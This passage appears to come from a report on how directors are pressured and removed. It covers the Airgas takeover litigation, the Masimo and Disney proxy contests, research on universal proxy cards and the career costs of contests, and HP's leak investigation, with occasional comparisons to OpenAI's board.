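Shareholders cast 73.9 million of the company's 83.6 million shares, so the bylaw had the support of just under 52 percent of the shares voted. The candidates received about 63 percent, or 46.7 million votes. That was enough to replace three directors whose terms had ended, but it would have been 9.3 million votes short of removing one mid-term. Holders of about 12 percent of the company's shares did not vote, and in a removal vote those shares would have counted in the director's favour.

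McCausland was off the board for eight days. On 23 September the directors, including the three newcomers, unanimously added a tenth seat and appointed him to it, but he did not regain the chairmanship. Air Products had little basis to object, because another bylaw it had proposed restricted the board's power to bring back defeated directors but exempted the chief executive. Still, shareholders had just voted against him by a wide margin, and a board that can create and fill seats can undo such a result.

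### Why the courts disagreed about the bylaw

Airgas sued to have the January bylaw declared invalid. The dispute was over a phrase in the charter, under which directors' terms ended at the annual meeting "in the third year following the year of their election". Directors elected in August 2008 would normally have served until the late summer of 2011, but the bylaw would have ended their terms that January.

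Chandler, then the head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, upheld the bylaw on 8 October 2010. He found the phrase ambiguous because the charter did not define "annual" or "year" and did not say that directors served for three years. Delaware courts resolve such ambiguities in favour of shareholders' voting rights. He reasoned that an annual meeting is one that happens once a year, and that January 2011 was in the third year after 2008. State law allows at most 13 months between annual meetings but sets no minimum gap.

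On this reading, the directors' terms would end at the 2011 annual meeting, whenever it took place, so the bylaw did not remove them. The bylaw also did not need 67 percent approval, because it changed only the meeting date and not the rules on directors' terms. Chandler thought any company worried by this could easily state a definite term in its charter.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on 23 November. Writing for all five justices in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.*, Ridgely (2010) agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but interpreted it according to how companies and lawyers had long understood it. Of 89 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 with staggered boards, 58 used similar wording, and 46 of those told their shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Air Products also used similar wording and told its own shareholders that its directors served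 three-year terms.

If the term was three years, or close to it, a bylaw that cut it by eight months conflicted with the charter and was void. The court also held that the bylaw amounted to removing the directors without cause. White & Case's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bylaw Amendment* highlights the key phrase, "de facto removal". The charter required 67 percent approval for such a removal, and the bylaw had received 45.8 percent. Ridgely relied on *Essential Enterprises*, a 1960 Delaware decision that struck down a bylaw allowing a simple majority to remove directors who had staggered three-year terms under the charter.

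Chandler went by the bylaw's wording and treated it as a rule about meeting dates, even if it had the same result as removing directors. Ridgely went by its effect on the directors. A director facing a rule change like the Ben & Jerry's term limit would want a judge who reasons like Ridgely, though his ruling rested on a charter that set both a term and a removal threshold.

Even after the ruling, shareholders with enough votes can openly abolish a staggered board, as *Roven v. Cotter* had established. Air Products lacked the votes to change the charter's protections that way, so it tried to get much the same result with a simple majority.

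Chandler later complained that, taken literally, the decision stops even a fully informed majority from moving the annual meeting at a company with a staggered board. This seems too strong, because Ridgely decided only that a four-month gap was too short. He accepted that companies have some latitude over dates and declined to say how much. But the decision did leave Airgas's shareholders worse off in one respect. Because the January bylaw had won a majority, Airgas no longer had to hold the special meeting it had promised for June, and those who voted for a January election had to wait until August or September.

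### What the three new directors did

Air Products had chosen three experienced businessmen. John Clancey had been chairman of the shipping company Maersk Inc., Robert Lumpkins had been vice chairman of the commodities trader Cargill, and Ted Miller had founded the wireless company Crown Castle. Air Products told shareholders that the three were independent, would consider its offer "without any bias" and would speak their minds in the boardroom.

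The three directors asked hard questions. Clancey challenged the economic assumptions behind the company's five-year plan and its expectations for an expensive new software system, and was "very impressed" with the answers. In early November the board told Air Products that Airgas was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. On 7 December the three wrote to the chairman that they had agreed to name that figure only to start talks, and that it was not the lowest price they would accept. They warned that it might now be misleading to describe the board as unanimous.

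In the same letter, the three newcomers asked for their own lawyers and a new financial adviser. Clancey later compared this to putting all their chips on the table in a poker game. Within days the board agreed to pay for their lawyers and hired a third bank, Credit Suisse. The three then publicly denied that the board was divided.

On 9 December Air Products raised its bid to $70 and called this its "best and final" offer. Credit Suisse told the board that the price was clearly too low, and on 21 December all ten directors rejected it. Clancey, one of the three directors Air Products had spent months getting elected, was now among the strongest defenders of the poison pill blocking its bid. He told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill."

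Arnold & Porter's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Airgas Pill* (2011) observes that Air Products' three nominees had promised only to make sure the board considered the offer, and did so. Chandler similarly noted that Air Products could have nominated people committed to letting shareholders decide, but had presented its candidates as open-minded, probably because that was more likely to win votes. Once elected, the nominees owed their duties to all of Airgas's shareholders, not to the company that had nominated them.

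The directors may have changed their minds because of what they learned inside the company. They had tested the forecasts, insisted on a fresh opinion and shown they would put a disagreement in writing. A less flattering explanation is that they came to see the company as their colleagues did. Management had prepared the forecasts, and Airgas was paying all three banks. Chandler heard much of the same evidence and wrote that he did not share the board's confidence in its analysis. He also found Miller a less convincing witness than Clancey.

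The directors' judgment on price looks good in hindsight. In 2015 Airgas agreed to be bought by the French company Air Liquide for $143 a share, about twice Air Products' final offer, although the stock market had also risen a great deal by then.

In either case, knowing that an interested party had nominated these directors gave shareholders little idea of how they would vote. That is consistent with Delaware's rule that such a nomination does not by itself make a director dependent. So anyone with the right to choose directors, whether a bidder or a safety-minded foundation, may find that those directors disagree with them a few months later.

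### How long the board could refuse

Air Products and some Airgas shareholders asked Chandler to order the board to lift the pill. Under Delaware law, directors who use such a defence must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate. A defence fails this test if it makes winning control of the board "realistically unattainable".

On 15 February 2011 Chandler ruled for Airgas with evident reluctance. He thought the pill had served its purpose, since shareholders had had a year to hear the board's case and knew all they needed to. But the state's Supreme Court had held that a low price could itself be a threat, because shareholders might sell for less than their shares were worth. Many Airgas shareholders were likely to take the $70 offer. In December, investors who trade on takeovers and similar events held 46 percent of the stock, and many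 had bought it for well under $70.

He then asked whether Air Products could still win control. One way was to call a special meeting and remove the whole board with 67 percent of the shares. Airgas's directors and officers held 11 percent, and about 12 percent of the shares had not voted in September. Air Products owned 2 percent, so without those shares it would have needed another 65 percentage points out of the remaining 75. Neither side's expert on shareholder voting could name a contested election in which a challenger had won by such a margin. Airgas's expert said it was possible with a sufficiently appealing offer, but when asked what that would be, he described it only as one that would win 67 percent of the vote.

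Chandler doubted that this route was realistic. The other route was to wait for the next annual meeting and win three more seats, which would require only a majority of the shares voted. He considered that very achievable. The Supreme Court had recently held that a defence is acceptable if it delays a bidder without stopping it forever. Air Products' unwillingness to wait another eight months was its own business decision.

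The distinction between delaying a bid and stopping it mattered more in law than in practice. Airgas's own expert testified that no bidder had ever taken over a staggered board by winning two annual elections in a row. Waiting was also expensive for Air Products, whose share price had fallen by roughly 10 to 15 percent when it announced the bid. Its finance chief said its shareholders had carried that burden for almost a year. Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill* reports that Air Products withdrew its $5.9 billion offer shortly after the ruling.

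The defences made the board much less accountable to shareholders. McCausland himself had no doubt that the offer would succeed if the board lifted the pill. The directors therefore blocked a sale that the owners of most of the shares probably wanted, after losing an election fought largely over that sale. They may well have been right about the price, but a board that was wrong could have used the same defences.

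### Evidence from other companies

Airgas fits a broader pattern. In their study of hostile bids, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian also found that companies with effective staggered boards stayed independent 61 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for other targets. The first bidder succeeded in 14 percent of bids for companies with these boards and 34 percent of bids for the others. They estimated that an effective staggered board reduced shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent in the nine months after a bid, because shareholders whose companies stayed independent generally did worse than if they had accepted the offer.

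Airgas's staggered board held even though it did not meet the study's definition of an effective one, since shareholders could in theory remove every director at once with 67 percent of the vote. No challenger has ever reached that threshold, so it gives shareholders very little power in practice, even though it is more generous to them than the default rule.

Bebchuk and his colleagues proposed that courts should stop a board from blocking a bid once it has lost one election over it. Chandler said he did not have to decide this, partly because the winners of the Airgas election came to agree with the board. Airgas's board had held out after losing that election. Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, had argued that boards do this so rarely that the problem was largely theoretical.

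It is harder to establish whether staggered boards hurt shareholders when there is no bid. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen reported in 2005 that companies with staggered boards tended to have lower market values, but weaker companies may be more likely to want protection, in which case the low value would have led to the staggered board. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe instead followed companies as they adopted or abandoned staggered boards. In 2017 they reported no evidence that these changes reduced value, and some evidence that staggered boards helped companies that depended on innovation or on long relationships with customers and suppliers.

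The Airgas litigation gave researchers an unusual chance to test how staggered boards affect company value, because one court weakened them and another restored them less than seven weeks later. Cohen and Charles Wang compared how the shares of affected companies moved after each ruling and concluded that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result lost its statistical significance under some reasonable changes to the sample, which Cohen and Wang disputed. In 2018 Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant effect on average and suggested that staggered boards help some companies and harm others, which is probably the safest reading of the evidence so far. All these studies measure value to shareholders, so they provide little evidence of how well a staggered board would protect a director whose job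 is to put safety first.

Only about a tenth of S&P 500 companies have a staggered board today. Ridgely counted 99 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 that had given theirs up in the decade before 2010, more than the 89 that still had one. The high rate of staggered boards among newly listed companies suggests that founders and early investors still value the protection when they write the rules, before outside shareholders have much say.

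### A bidder that wanted votes

Air Products put some personal pressure on Airgas's leaders. Its lawsuit accused McCausland of breaching his duties by exercising stock options in January 2010, a claim that Chandler dismissed along with the others. The companies also fought in the media. In one email, McGlade wrote that his public relations firm was behind one news story and that he suspected someone had planted another.

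But Air Products was trying to buy a company, and Chandler's long account of the contest describes no attempt to shame a director into resigning. A resignation would have helped it little, because the remaining directors could presumably have filled the seat, as they did when they brought McCausland back. Air Products needed shareholders' votes, and the staggered terms and the 67 percent threshold determined how many it needed and when it could use them.

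Airgas's directors also had the company's support. Management supplied the forecasts that justified their refusal, the company paid for their banks and lawyers, and the chief executive wanted them to hold out. In 2023, management and most of the staff opposed OpenAI's directors. Directors in that position could still decide within a week to resign, even with three-year terms and a 67 percent removal threshold.

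## Proxy contests aimed at named directors at Masimo and Disney

Air Products wanted to buy Airgas, so it mattered little which three directors lost their seats. Since September 2022, challengers at American companies have had more reason to target a particular director, because the universal proxy card lets shareholders reject one director and keep the rest. At Masimo, a maker of hospital monitors, an investment fund won four seats in two elections 15 months apart and unseated the founder. At Disney, a much better-known investor ran against a named director and lost by about two to one.

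### How a contest is fought

A challenger must nominate its candidates before a deadline in the company's bylaws, which also list what it must disclose. Federal rules set no minimum shareholding, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Universal Proxy Cards*, but the challenger must ask the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting shares for their support, so it can't approach only a few friendly funds.

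Much of the campaign now happens before the deadline. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026) describes activist investors privately pressing companies to settle and using public letters, websites and press coverage to win over other shareholders. Companies respond with their own letters and presentations, and both sides attack each other's candidates by name.

The largest shareholders are the most important audience in a proxy contest. Jha (2024), in *Do Activists Align with Larger Mutual Funds?*, estimated institutions' preferences from their past votes and found that hedge funds tended to design their campaigns to match them. Campaigns that matched more closely received more votes. A challenger may therefore make a particular charge against a director because large funds care about it, even if the challenger's real interest is something else.

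Two firms, ISS and its rival Glass Lewis, then advise investors how to vote. In *Who Are the Real Winners Under UPC?*, Giblin and Black quote an adviser who says that companies can survive a negative ISS recommendation, but that challengers effectively need the support of at least one of the two firms.

Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) explains that before the universal proxy card, shareholders had to choose between the company's whole slate and the challenger's. With this card, which lists both sides' nominees, if four people stand for two seats, the two with the most votes win.

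Either side can end the contest early by settling, usually with the company giving the challenger one or more seats. Both have good reason to settle. *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2014) cites an estimate by the researcher Gantchev that a typical contest costs the challenger $10.7 million, about two-thirds of the gross return from a typical campaign.

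### Masimo's rules on nominations

In February 2022 Masimo announced that it would buy Sound United, a consumer audio company, for $1 billion. Masimo's shares fell by more than 35 percent within a day. *Founder vs. activist* (Brady, 2024) recounts how the drop attracted Politan Capital Management, a hedge fund that Quentin Koffey had started the year before. By August Politan owned almost 9 percent of Masimo. Koffey saw the Sound United deal as a sign that nobody on the board could restrain Joe Kiani, who had founded Masimo in 1989 and was its chairman and chief executive.

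Koffey met Kiani in early September and expressed interest in a board seat. A week later the board rewrote its bylaws and adopted a poison pill, according to a statement by Politan (2022). One new rule required any investment fund that nominated a director to disclose its own investors and their other holdings.

Masimo said it wanted more transparency about activists. It was fighting Apple over patents and trade secrets at the time, so it had a reason to ask who was paying for an attempt to change its board. But Politan said the new bylaws demanded information that a shareholder might not have or might be forbidden to disclose. A fund that couldn't provide that information could not have nominated anyone.

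Kiani's employment agreement was a bigger obstacle. It gave him shares worth 5 percent of the company, plus cash, if a third of the board was replaced, which meant two of the five directors. Politan valued the payment at $445 million, Brady puts it at about $600 million, and Mayer Brown, a law firm, says it could reach $1 billion. Electing two challengers would have cost the shareholders' own company a large sum. The agreement also penalised the board for appointing a lead independent director.

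Politan sued in October 2022. In February 2023 Masimo withdrew the contested bylaws and Kiani waived his rights to the payment for the coming election. *Chancery Grants Full $18M 'Mootness' Fee To Politan Counsel* (Zanki, 2023) reports that Masimo said it had done so to calm the contest and called the lawsuit self-interested. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded Politan's lawyers the full $17.75 million they asked for. He said that keeping shareholders' right to choose directors benefited all of them, even if the challenger gained too.

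Cook never had to rule on whether the bylaws were lawful. Still, a company that adopts new bylaws a week after meeting a critic can expect a judge to ask why, and it may have to pay a similar fee if it can't justify them.

### Two elections

Masimo had a staggered board, and only two of its five seats were up for election in June 2023. Politan nominated Koffey and Michelle Brennan, a former Johnson & Johnson executive. MassDevice reported that Masimo offered to seat Brennan but not Koffey if shareholders supported expanding the board to seven.

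Masimo attacked Koffey personally in an investor presentation, criticizing his "Unprincipled, Self-Serving Behavior and Dangerous Agenda" (Masimo, 2023). A few days before the vote, the company warned that electing him would "risk the loss of its senior leadership and engineering teams", according to Orange County Business Journal's *Masimo Loses Proxy Battle to Activist*. ISS supported Politan's candidates. Fortune (2024) reported that ISS considered Kiani inventive but thought he ran a public company as if he owned it.

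Politan won both seats in June 2023 and two more in September 2024. The vote counts come from Masimo's *Form 8-K* (2023) and *Form 8-K* (2024).

| Election | Candidate | Nominated by | Votes for (millions) | Percentage of votes on that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Michelle Brennan | Politan | 36.4 | 77 |
| | Quentin Koffey | Politan | 30.7 | 65 |
| | Julie Shimer | Masimo | 15.1 | 32 |
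| | H Michael Cohen | Masimo | 10.6 | 22 |
| September 2024 | William Jellison | Politan | 34.1 | 70 |
| | Darlene Solomon | Politan | 29.8 | 61 |
| | Joe Kiani | Masimo | 19.5 | 40 |
| | Christopher Chavez | Masimo | 14.0 | 29 |

In 2023 Koffey received 5.7 million fewer votes than Brennan, a gap of about 12 percent of the shares voted. The gap is a rough measure of how many votes he lost to the personal attacks, although shareholders are often less willing to elect a fund's own manager than an outsider the fund has nominated. He still received twice as many votes as Shimer.

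The staggered board held Politan off for 15 months, until Politan won a second election in a row. Air Products had been unwilling to wait for a second election, but it was trying to buy its target and Politan was not. Waiting for the next meeting costs an investor with a 9 percent stake much less than it costs a bidder with a multibillion-dollar offer open. Staggered terms are therefore a weaker defence against a patient shareholder than against a buyer.

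Masimo's board also benefited from a rule that shareholders needed the votes of 75 percent of all shares to repeal bylaws the board had adopted on its own. At both meetings Politan's side asked them to repeal any such bylaws made since April 2023. Holders of about two-thirds of all shares agreed the first time and slightly fewer the second, so both proposals failed. The threshold did not protect directors whose terms were ending. Shareholders at the 2023 meeting also approved the company's own proposal to phase out the staggered board, with 46.7 million shares in favour and fewer than 44,000 against.

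### Two directors who said they could not see enough

Koffey and Brennan won two seats but were still a minority on the board. In March 2024 Masimo announced that it would explore separating its consumer business, a move that would leave Kiani running the medical company and chairing the new consumer company. According to Brady, the details surprised Politan. Days later Politan announced a second contest and said that Kiani had denied its directors "basic information" they needed to make decisions.

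Masimo, by contrast, said that the two directors had received "all requested information", attended every board meeting and still refused to do their duty. Politan quoted this passage in its reply, *Correcting the Record on Masimos False Claims and Misrepresentations*. Masimo also pointed out that Koffey sat on the audit committee and had free access to the company's auditor. Politan answered that Masimo had dropped one of its accusations against Koffey from a court motion after the two sides exchanged evidence.

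Both sides wanted votes when they made these claims, and no court decided which was right. The complaint about information is plausible for the separation plan, since the plan would have changed what Kiani controlled and the directors had good reason to want the details early. OpenAI's directors had a similar grievance over the launch of ChatGPT. But a director can also use such a complaint to justify a campaign he already intended to run, and Koffey's fund had a large stake in the result.

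Masimo sued Politan in federal court in California, accusing it of misleading shareholders. It also postponed its annual meeting from 25 July to 19 September. A Delaware judge refused to order an earlier meeting but sped up Politan's lawsuit (Pappas, 2024, *Chancery Keeps Masimo Meeting Date, Speeds Up Politan Suit*).

The federal judge, James Selna, declined to block Politan's campaign because Masimo had not adequately shown an economic loss and Politan had by then corrected some of its statements (Medical Device Network, 2024). Politan maintained that nobody had forced it to make corrections. It announced its victory in a press release on 12 September, while the ruling was still under seal, and Selna held both the fund and Koffey in contempt. He found that the release gave Politan an unfair advantage because Masimo, bound by the same seal, "could not meaningfully reply". Masimo then asked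 him to invalidate Politan's proxy card, in a brief that Politan (2024) described as a threat to "inject chaos" into the meeting, but the vote went ahead.

Selna's reasoning would apply to many leaks about directors whose duty of confidentiality stops them from replying. The court could punish this breach because it had issued the order, but usually no judge is monitoring the press coverage of those directors. The penalty also didn't change the result, since Politan's candidates won by more than 10 million votes a week later.

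### Why the staff revolt failed

Before the 2024 vote, about 280 of Masimo's engineers signed a letter saying they "may not continue with the company if Joe Kiani is replaced". Bilal Muhsin, the chief operating officer and Kiani's likely successor, said he would leave. Kiani said he would leave too, and predicted that his departure would end the succession plan. Masimo published the employees' letters as part of its campaign.

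Less than a year earlier, a similar threat had brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. The threat from Masimo's engineers was much weaker. They were a small part of a company with several thousand employees, while about nine in ten of OpenAI's staff had signed. The engineers wrote only that they might leave, and they had no other employer ready to hire them all, as OpenAI's staff had in Microsoft. Analysts at the investment bank Needham doubted that all the engineers would leave, according to MedTech Dive.

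The decision at Masimo also belonged to thousands of shareholders, and the largest were institutions for which Masimo was one holding among many. At OpenAI, four directors had to decide within days, and each would have carried personal responsibility for the company's collapse. Masimo's shareholders had already heard the warning in 2023 and elected Koffey anyway. Muhsin was still at the company fifteen months later, when he repeated the warning.

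Those shareholders had also heard a case against Kiani for two years. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Politan explained itself at length in letters and presentations. It had its own lawyers and money, and could cite an undisputed 35 percent fall in the share price. Its candidates did not seek approval from Kiani's employees.

Kiani resigned as chief executive on the day of the vote and sued over his employment agreement the same day, asking a California court to declare that he had left for "Good Reason". The board made Brennan interim chief executive. Muhsin was still at the company on 25 September, when he and the finance chief said in its announcement that they were "excited about the strong momentum of the business". Masimo kept its financial forecast for the quarter. The company did not collapse in the six days after the vote, but that is too short a time to show whether the engineers stayed.

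After the election, Masimo, whose board now had a Politan-backed majority, sued Kiani and the investment firm RTW, alleging "empty voting", which means voting shares without bearing the usual financial risk of owning them. It later dropped Kiani from the case. A judge allowed the rest to proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Masimo suit over claimed shareholder collusion scheme*. That ruling means only that the allegations were detailed enough to test. Kiani's law firm, Hueston Hennigan, called the claim meritless and said that Masimo's lead independent director had investigated and rejected it during the contest.

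### Peltz against Lagomasino

Nelson Peltz, who had pressed Unilever over the Ben & Jerry's boycott, sought two seats on Disney's board in 2024 for himself and Jay Rasulo, a former Disney executive. All 12 directors were up for election, so Peltz's fund, Trian, had to name the two its candidates should replace. It named Maria Elena Lagomasino, who ran an investment firm for wealthy clients, and Michael Froman, a former president at Mastercard.

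Peltz's main criticisms, according to Fortune (2024), were that the board had botched the succession to Bob Iger, the chief executive, and had failed to make streaming profitable. He also complained that Iger had too little of his own money at stake. These were criticisms of Iger and the whole board, so Lagomasino and Froman shared responsibility with the directors Peltz was willing to keep. According to Cartoon Brew's *Disney Defeats Billionaire's Attempt To Take Over Its Board Seats*, Peltz had also questioned why Marvel films cast so many women and Black people, which gave some shareholders a reason to doubt his motives for seeking a seat.

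As part of its defense, Disney released an animated video in which Professor Ludwig Von Drake, Donald Duck's uncle, made the company's case to its many small shareholders. Among proxy advisers, ISS recommended Peltz and Glass Lewis recommended the company's directors. According to Giblin and Black, none of the five largest asset managers backed a challenger.

Reuters reported that Peltz had lost before the meeting on 3 April began. All 12 Disney directors kept their seats, and nine received more than 90 percent of the votes, according to TheWrap's *Disney Candidates Won Overwhelming Majority of Votes at Shareholder Meeting*. Holders of about 68 percent of the shares voted. Sumability's *Disney Board Overwhelmingly Reelected Despite Activist Challenge* (2024) gives the figures for the people at the centre of the contest.

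| Candidate | Role in the contest | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Iger | Chief executive | 94 |
| Michael Froman | Rasulo's target | 88 |
| Maria Elena Lagomasino | Peltz's target | 63 |
| Nelson Peltz | Challenger | 31 |
| Jay Rasulo | Challenger | 12 |

Lagomasino's 63 percent and Peltz's 31 percent add up to 94 percent, the same as Iger's share. Nearly everyone who voted for Peltz seems to have withheld a vote only from Lagomasino. She won comfortably, but finished about 25 points behind Froman, who faced a weaker opponent and the same criticism of the board. How badly a director does in such a contest depends a good deal on who runs against them.

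Politan had stronger support than Peltz. Both advisory firms backed it in September 2024, and investors could blame Masimo's board for a specific event, the company's disastrous purchase. Many shareholders may have shared Peltz's complaint about Disney's strategy, but he did not persuade enough of them that replacing Lagomasino with him would fix the problem.

### What the universal card changed

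Many people expected the universal proxy card to help challengers, since a shareholder unwilling to replace a whole board might still vote to replace its weakest member. The most detailed test, Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025), covers late-stage contests at the annual meetings of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and smaller American firms, from January 2018 to August 2025. Of the 76 contests, 56 went to a vote.

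| Outcome | Before the card (31 votes) | With the card (25 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Company won every seat | 61% | 52% |
| Challenger won at least one seat | 39% | 48% |
| Challenger won exactly one seat | 10% | 24% |
| Challenger won at least half the seats it sought | 39% | 24% |
| Average gap in support for the last seat | 33 points | 25 points |

Before the universal proxy card, challengers won every seat they sought in 29 percent of votes. Since then they have done so only at Masimo, which Sidley treats as an exception because "fundamental corporate failures were at issue". Shareholders who want change now tend to vote for the least change available. Average support for fund managers who run campaigns and stand as candidates themselves has also fallen, from 44 to 39 percent.

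The samples are small, and the increase from 39 to 48 percent, from 12 contests out of 31 to 12 out of 25, could easily be chance. Single-seat wins rose from three to six. Sidley also defends companies against activists, so its conclusion that companies face "less downside risk" from a vote suits its business. But its overall findings agree with other counts. Giblin and Black, who work for the data firm Diligent, report that activists at American companies won 176 seats in 2022, 161 in 2023 and 155 in 2024, including settlements. In nine big contests between July 2023 and June 2024, challengers won seats in only one, at the railway company Norfolk Southern.

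Index funds account for some of this. Vanguard supported the company's full slate in all nine contests, State Street in eight and BlackRock in seven. A director whom those funds trust can survive a great deal of criticism, but may have little time to recover after losing their support.

The card still leaves individual directors more exposed. Sidley finds that support has risen for most company candidates in these contests, but not for those at the bottom of the slate. Once a challenger has made a convincing case, shareholders tend to choose between its best candidate and the company's most vulnerable director. Sidley advises directors to regularly ask themselves whether they are still right for the job, and to "raise a hand" if they may not be. That is sensible advice for a director who has stopped contributing, but the company's own lawyers would give the same advice to a director who is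 vulnerable because she opposed a popular decision.

By 2026 most activist campaigns ended without a shareholder vote. Of the 98 campaigns that Saffari counted as concluded that year, six reached a vote, and 57 of the 58 seats activists gained came from settlements. Diligent counted 84 of 85 seats from settlements in the first half of the year, according to Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026). In that period 12 American contests advanced, 64 percent fewer than in 2022. Barclays counted 41 of 45 seats from settlements in the first quarter. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), which reports the Barclays figure, attributes the preference for settling largely to uncertainty about how shareholders will vote, now that they can choose candidates from both sides and the big funds and advisory firms are changing their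 practices.

A settlement saves both sides a great deal of money, but it lets the board, instead of shareholders, decide whether a director stays. At Disney, shareholders reelected Lagomasino with 63 percent of the vote. In a settlement, her colleagues would have made that decision, knowing that the challenger would end the contest if she left.

### What a contest costs a director

Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), in *Shareholder democracy in play*, collected every American proxy contest from 1996 to 2010 and followed the careers of the directors involved. Four years after a contest, more than 80 percent had left the board of the targeted company. Over five years, the number of seats they held on other boards fell by more than 30 percent. Fos (2013), in *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, estimates that the median director loses more than $1.9 million in income over the 12 years until retirement.

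Those figures alone can't show that contests damage careers, because challengers pick companies that are doing badly, and directors of such companies might have lost seats anyway. Fos and Tsoutsoura dealt with this by using staggered boards, where only one class of directors is up for election when a challenger arrives. The other directors sat on the same board and share the same company's record, and the election schedule was set years before.

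Directors who faced election lost an average of 0.65 seats on other boards, about 50% more than the 0.44 lost by colleagues who were not up for election that year. The difference is hard to explain as punishment for poor work, because nothing suggests that the directors who faced election had performed worse. They also received more media coverage. Independent directors lost more seats on other boards than company insiders did.

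Directors who kept their seats lost an average of 0.36 seats on other boards, while those whom shareholders voted out lost 0.81. The data don't show how much of that gap, if any, is deserved. Shareholders presumably voted out the directors they thought were worst, but other companies may also avoid someone who has lost a public election without looking closely at the reasons.

Gow and colleagues studied a wider range of campaigns, 1,490 between 2004 and 2012, and measured how many directors left within two years. Only a quarter of the campaigns became proxy contests, and 8 percent reached a contested election.

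| Type of campaign | Percentage of directors who left |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Activist made no public demand about the board | 15.7 |
| Activist wanted board changes but started no contest | 20.7 |
| Proxy contest | 21.4 |

The last two rows are almost the same, so a campaign can remove directors at about the usual rate for a contest without starting one. After allowing for company performance and other differences, being at a targeted company raised a director's chance of leaving by about 9 percentage points. Directors the activist named were about 14 points more likely to leave by the following year than other directors at companies facing a contest. Even among directors at the same company in the same year, being named raised the chance by about 10 points.

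The two studies disagree, however, about whether directors lose seats on other boards. Gow and colleagues found no such loss, even for directors whom activists had named, and still found none when they applied Fos and Tsoutsoura's method to their own data. They suspect that the difference comes from the periods and the data, since Fos and Tsoutsoura appear to have also counted seats at private companies and nonprofits. Directors in Fos and Tsoutsoura's sample held 2.2 other seats on average, against about 0.6 in the later study. If the broader count explains the difference, the damage may fall mainly on private-company and nonprofit seats, which outsiders seldom notice. The harm to a director's wider reputation is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a higher risk of losing the seat under attack.

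There is some evidence that campaigns punish the right people. Gow and colleagues found that directors' departures were more closely tied to poor share performance at targeted companies than elsewhere, as one would expect if activists were holding boards to account. In *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, Fos (2017) found that targeted companies' shares rose by an average of 6.5 percent around the announcement of contests from 1994 to 2012, after adjusting for the market. Contests over business strategy helped shareholders most, while those over governance or company financing did not raise the company's value.

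So directors seem to leave partly because of how the company has performed and partly because the challenger wants their seat. Gow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a director left because an activist demanded it or because the campaign made the job unpleasant. They also don't claim that the right number of directors leave. All of these studies judge directors by shareholder returns, so they would count a director who gave up profit for safety as a poor performer.

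## Leaks and private investigations at Hewlett-Packard and Compuware

At Masimo and Disney, challengers attacked directors in public and the companies answered in public. Opponents can also pressure directors by collecting private information about them. In 2005 and 2006, investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) tricked phone companies into handing over the call records of HP's own directors. HP admitted the main facts. In 2013, directors of Compuware, a Detroit software company, met a representative of an investment fund who, by their account, had brought folders of personal material about them. The main facts of that meeting are still in dispute.

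### The search for a leaker

Somebody on HP's board was telling reporters about the board's confidential discussions. According to HP's September 2006 filing with the SEC, outside lawyers interviewed the directors in early 2005 but failed to find the source. Patricia Dunn had just become the board's non-executive chair, and other directors asked her to keep looking. She started an investigation that ran from April to August 2005 and also failed. After new leaks in January 2006, she and Mark Hurd, the chief executive, agreed to try again.

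Dunn had good reason to want to stop the leaks. She told Congress that the January leaks involved another listed company, CSC, and may have moved its share price by as much as 8 percent. Directors also tend to stop speaking frankly when they expect their words to appear in the press.

The investigators got the phone records by "pretexting", or impersonating people to obtain their information. Representative Edward Markey said at a hearing that the operation had invaded the privacy of seven directors, nine reporters, two employees and some of their relatives (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, 2006). The investigators also followed people and searched rubbish.

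At least one HP employee objected at the time. In February 2006 Vince Nye, of HP's investigations group, wrote to his manager that the method was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked the team to stop. Kevin Hunsaker, the company's chief ethics lawyer, was running the second investigation. A week before Nye wrote, Nye's manager had told Hunsaker that investigators used a ruse on phone operators, and Hunsaker had replied, "I shouldn't have asked."

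How much Dunn understood is less clear. The investigators had targeted her too, and in testimony described in InternetNews' *Dunn Distances Herself from HP Probe Tactics*, she said she first heard of pretexting in June 2006, after the investigation had ended. She told the committee she had thought the records came from public sources and had been assured, when she asked, that everything was legal. But the committee's exhibits included a report, emailed to her in July 2005, that investigators obtained call records "verbally" from phone companies. Someone with no legal training might not have recognised this as fraud, but it should have made Dunn wonder why a phone company would read out a customer's calls to a stranger.

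### A director who would not resign

The second investigation identified George Keyworth as the leaker. At a board meeting on 18 May 2006 he acknowledged it, the other directors asked him to resign, and he refused.

HP was a Delaware corporation, so only its shareholders could remove Keyworth, even after he had admitted a serious breach of confidence. The board could do little more than decline to nominate him for another term, which it decided to do on 31 August. He could have kept his seat until the next election. At the hearing, Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district included HP's headquarters, asked where a public company is supposed to turn when a director won't stop talking.

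The rule that directors can't vote each other out protects dissenters. Without it, a majority could expel a colleague who had opposed a popular product and call that person a leaker. But the rule may have made a secret investigation more tempting at HP. Since the directors couldn't vote the leaker out, they needed evidence embarrassing enough to make him leave.

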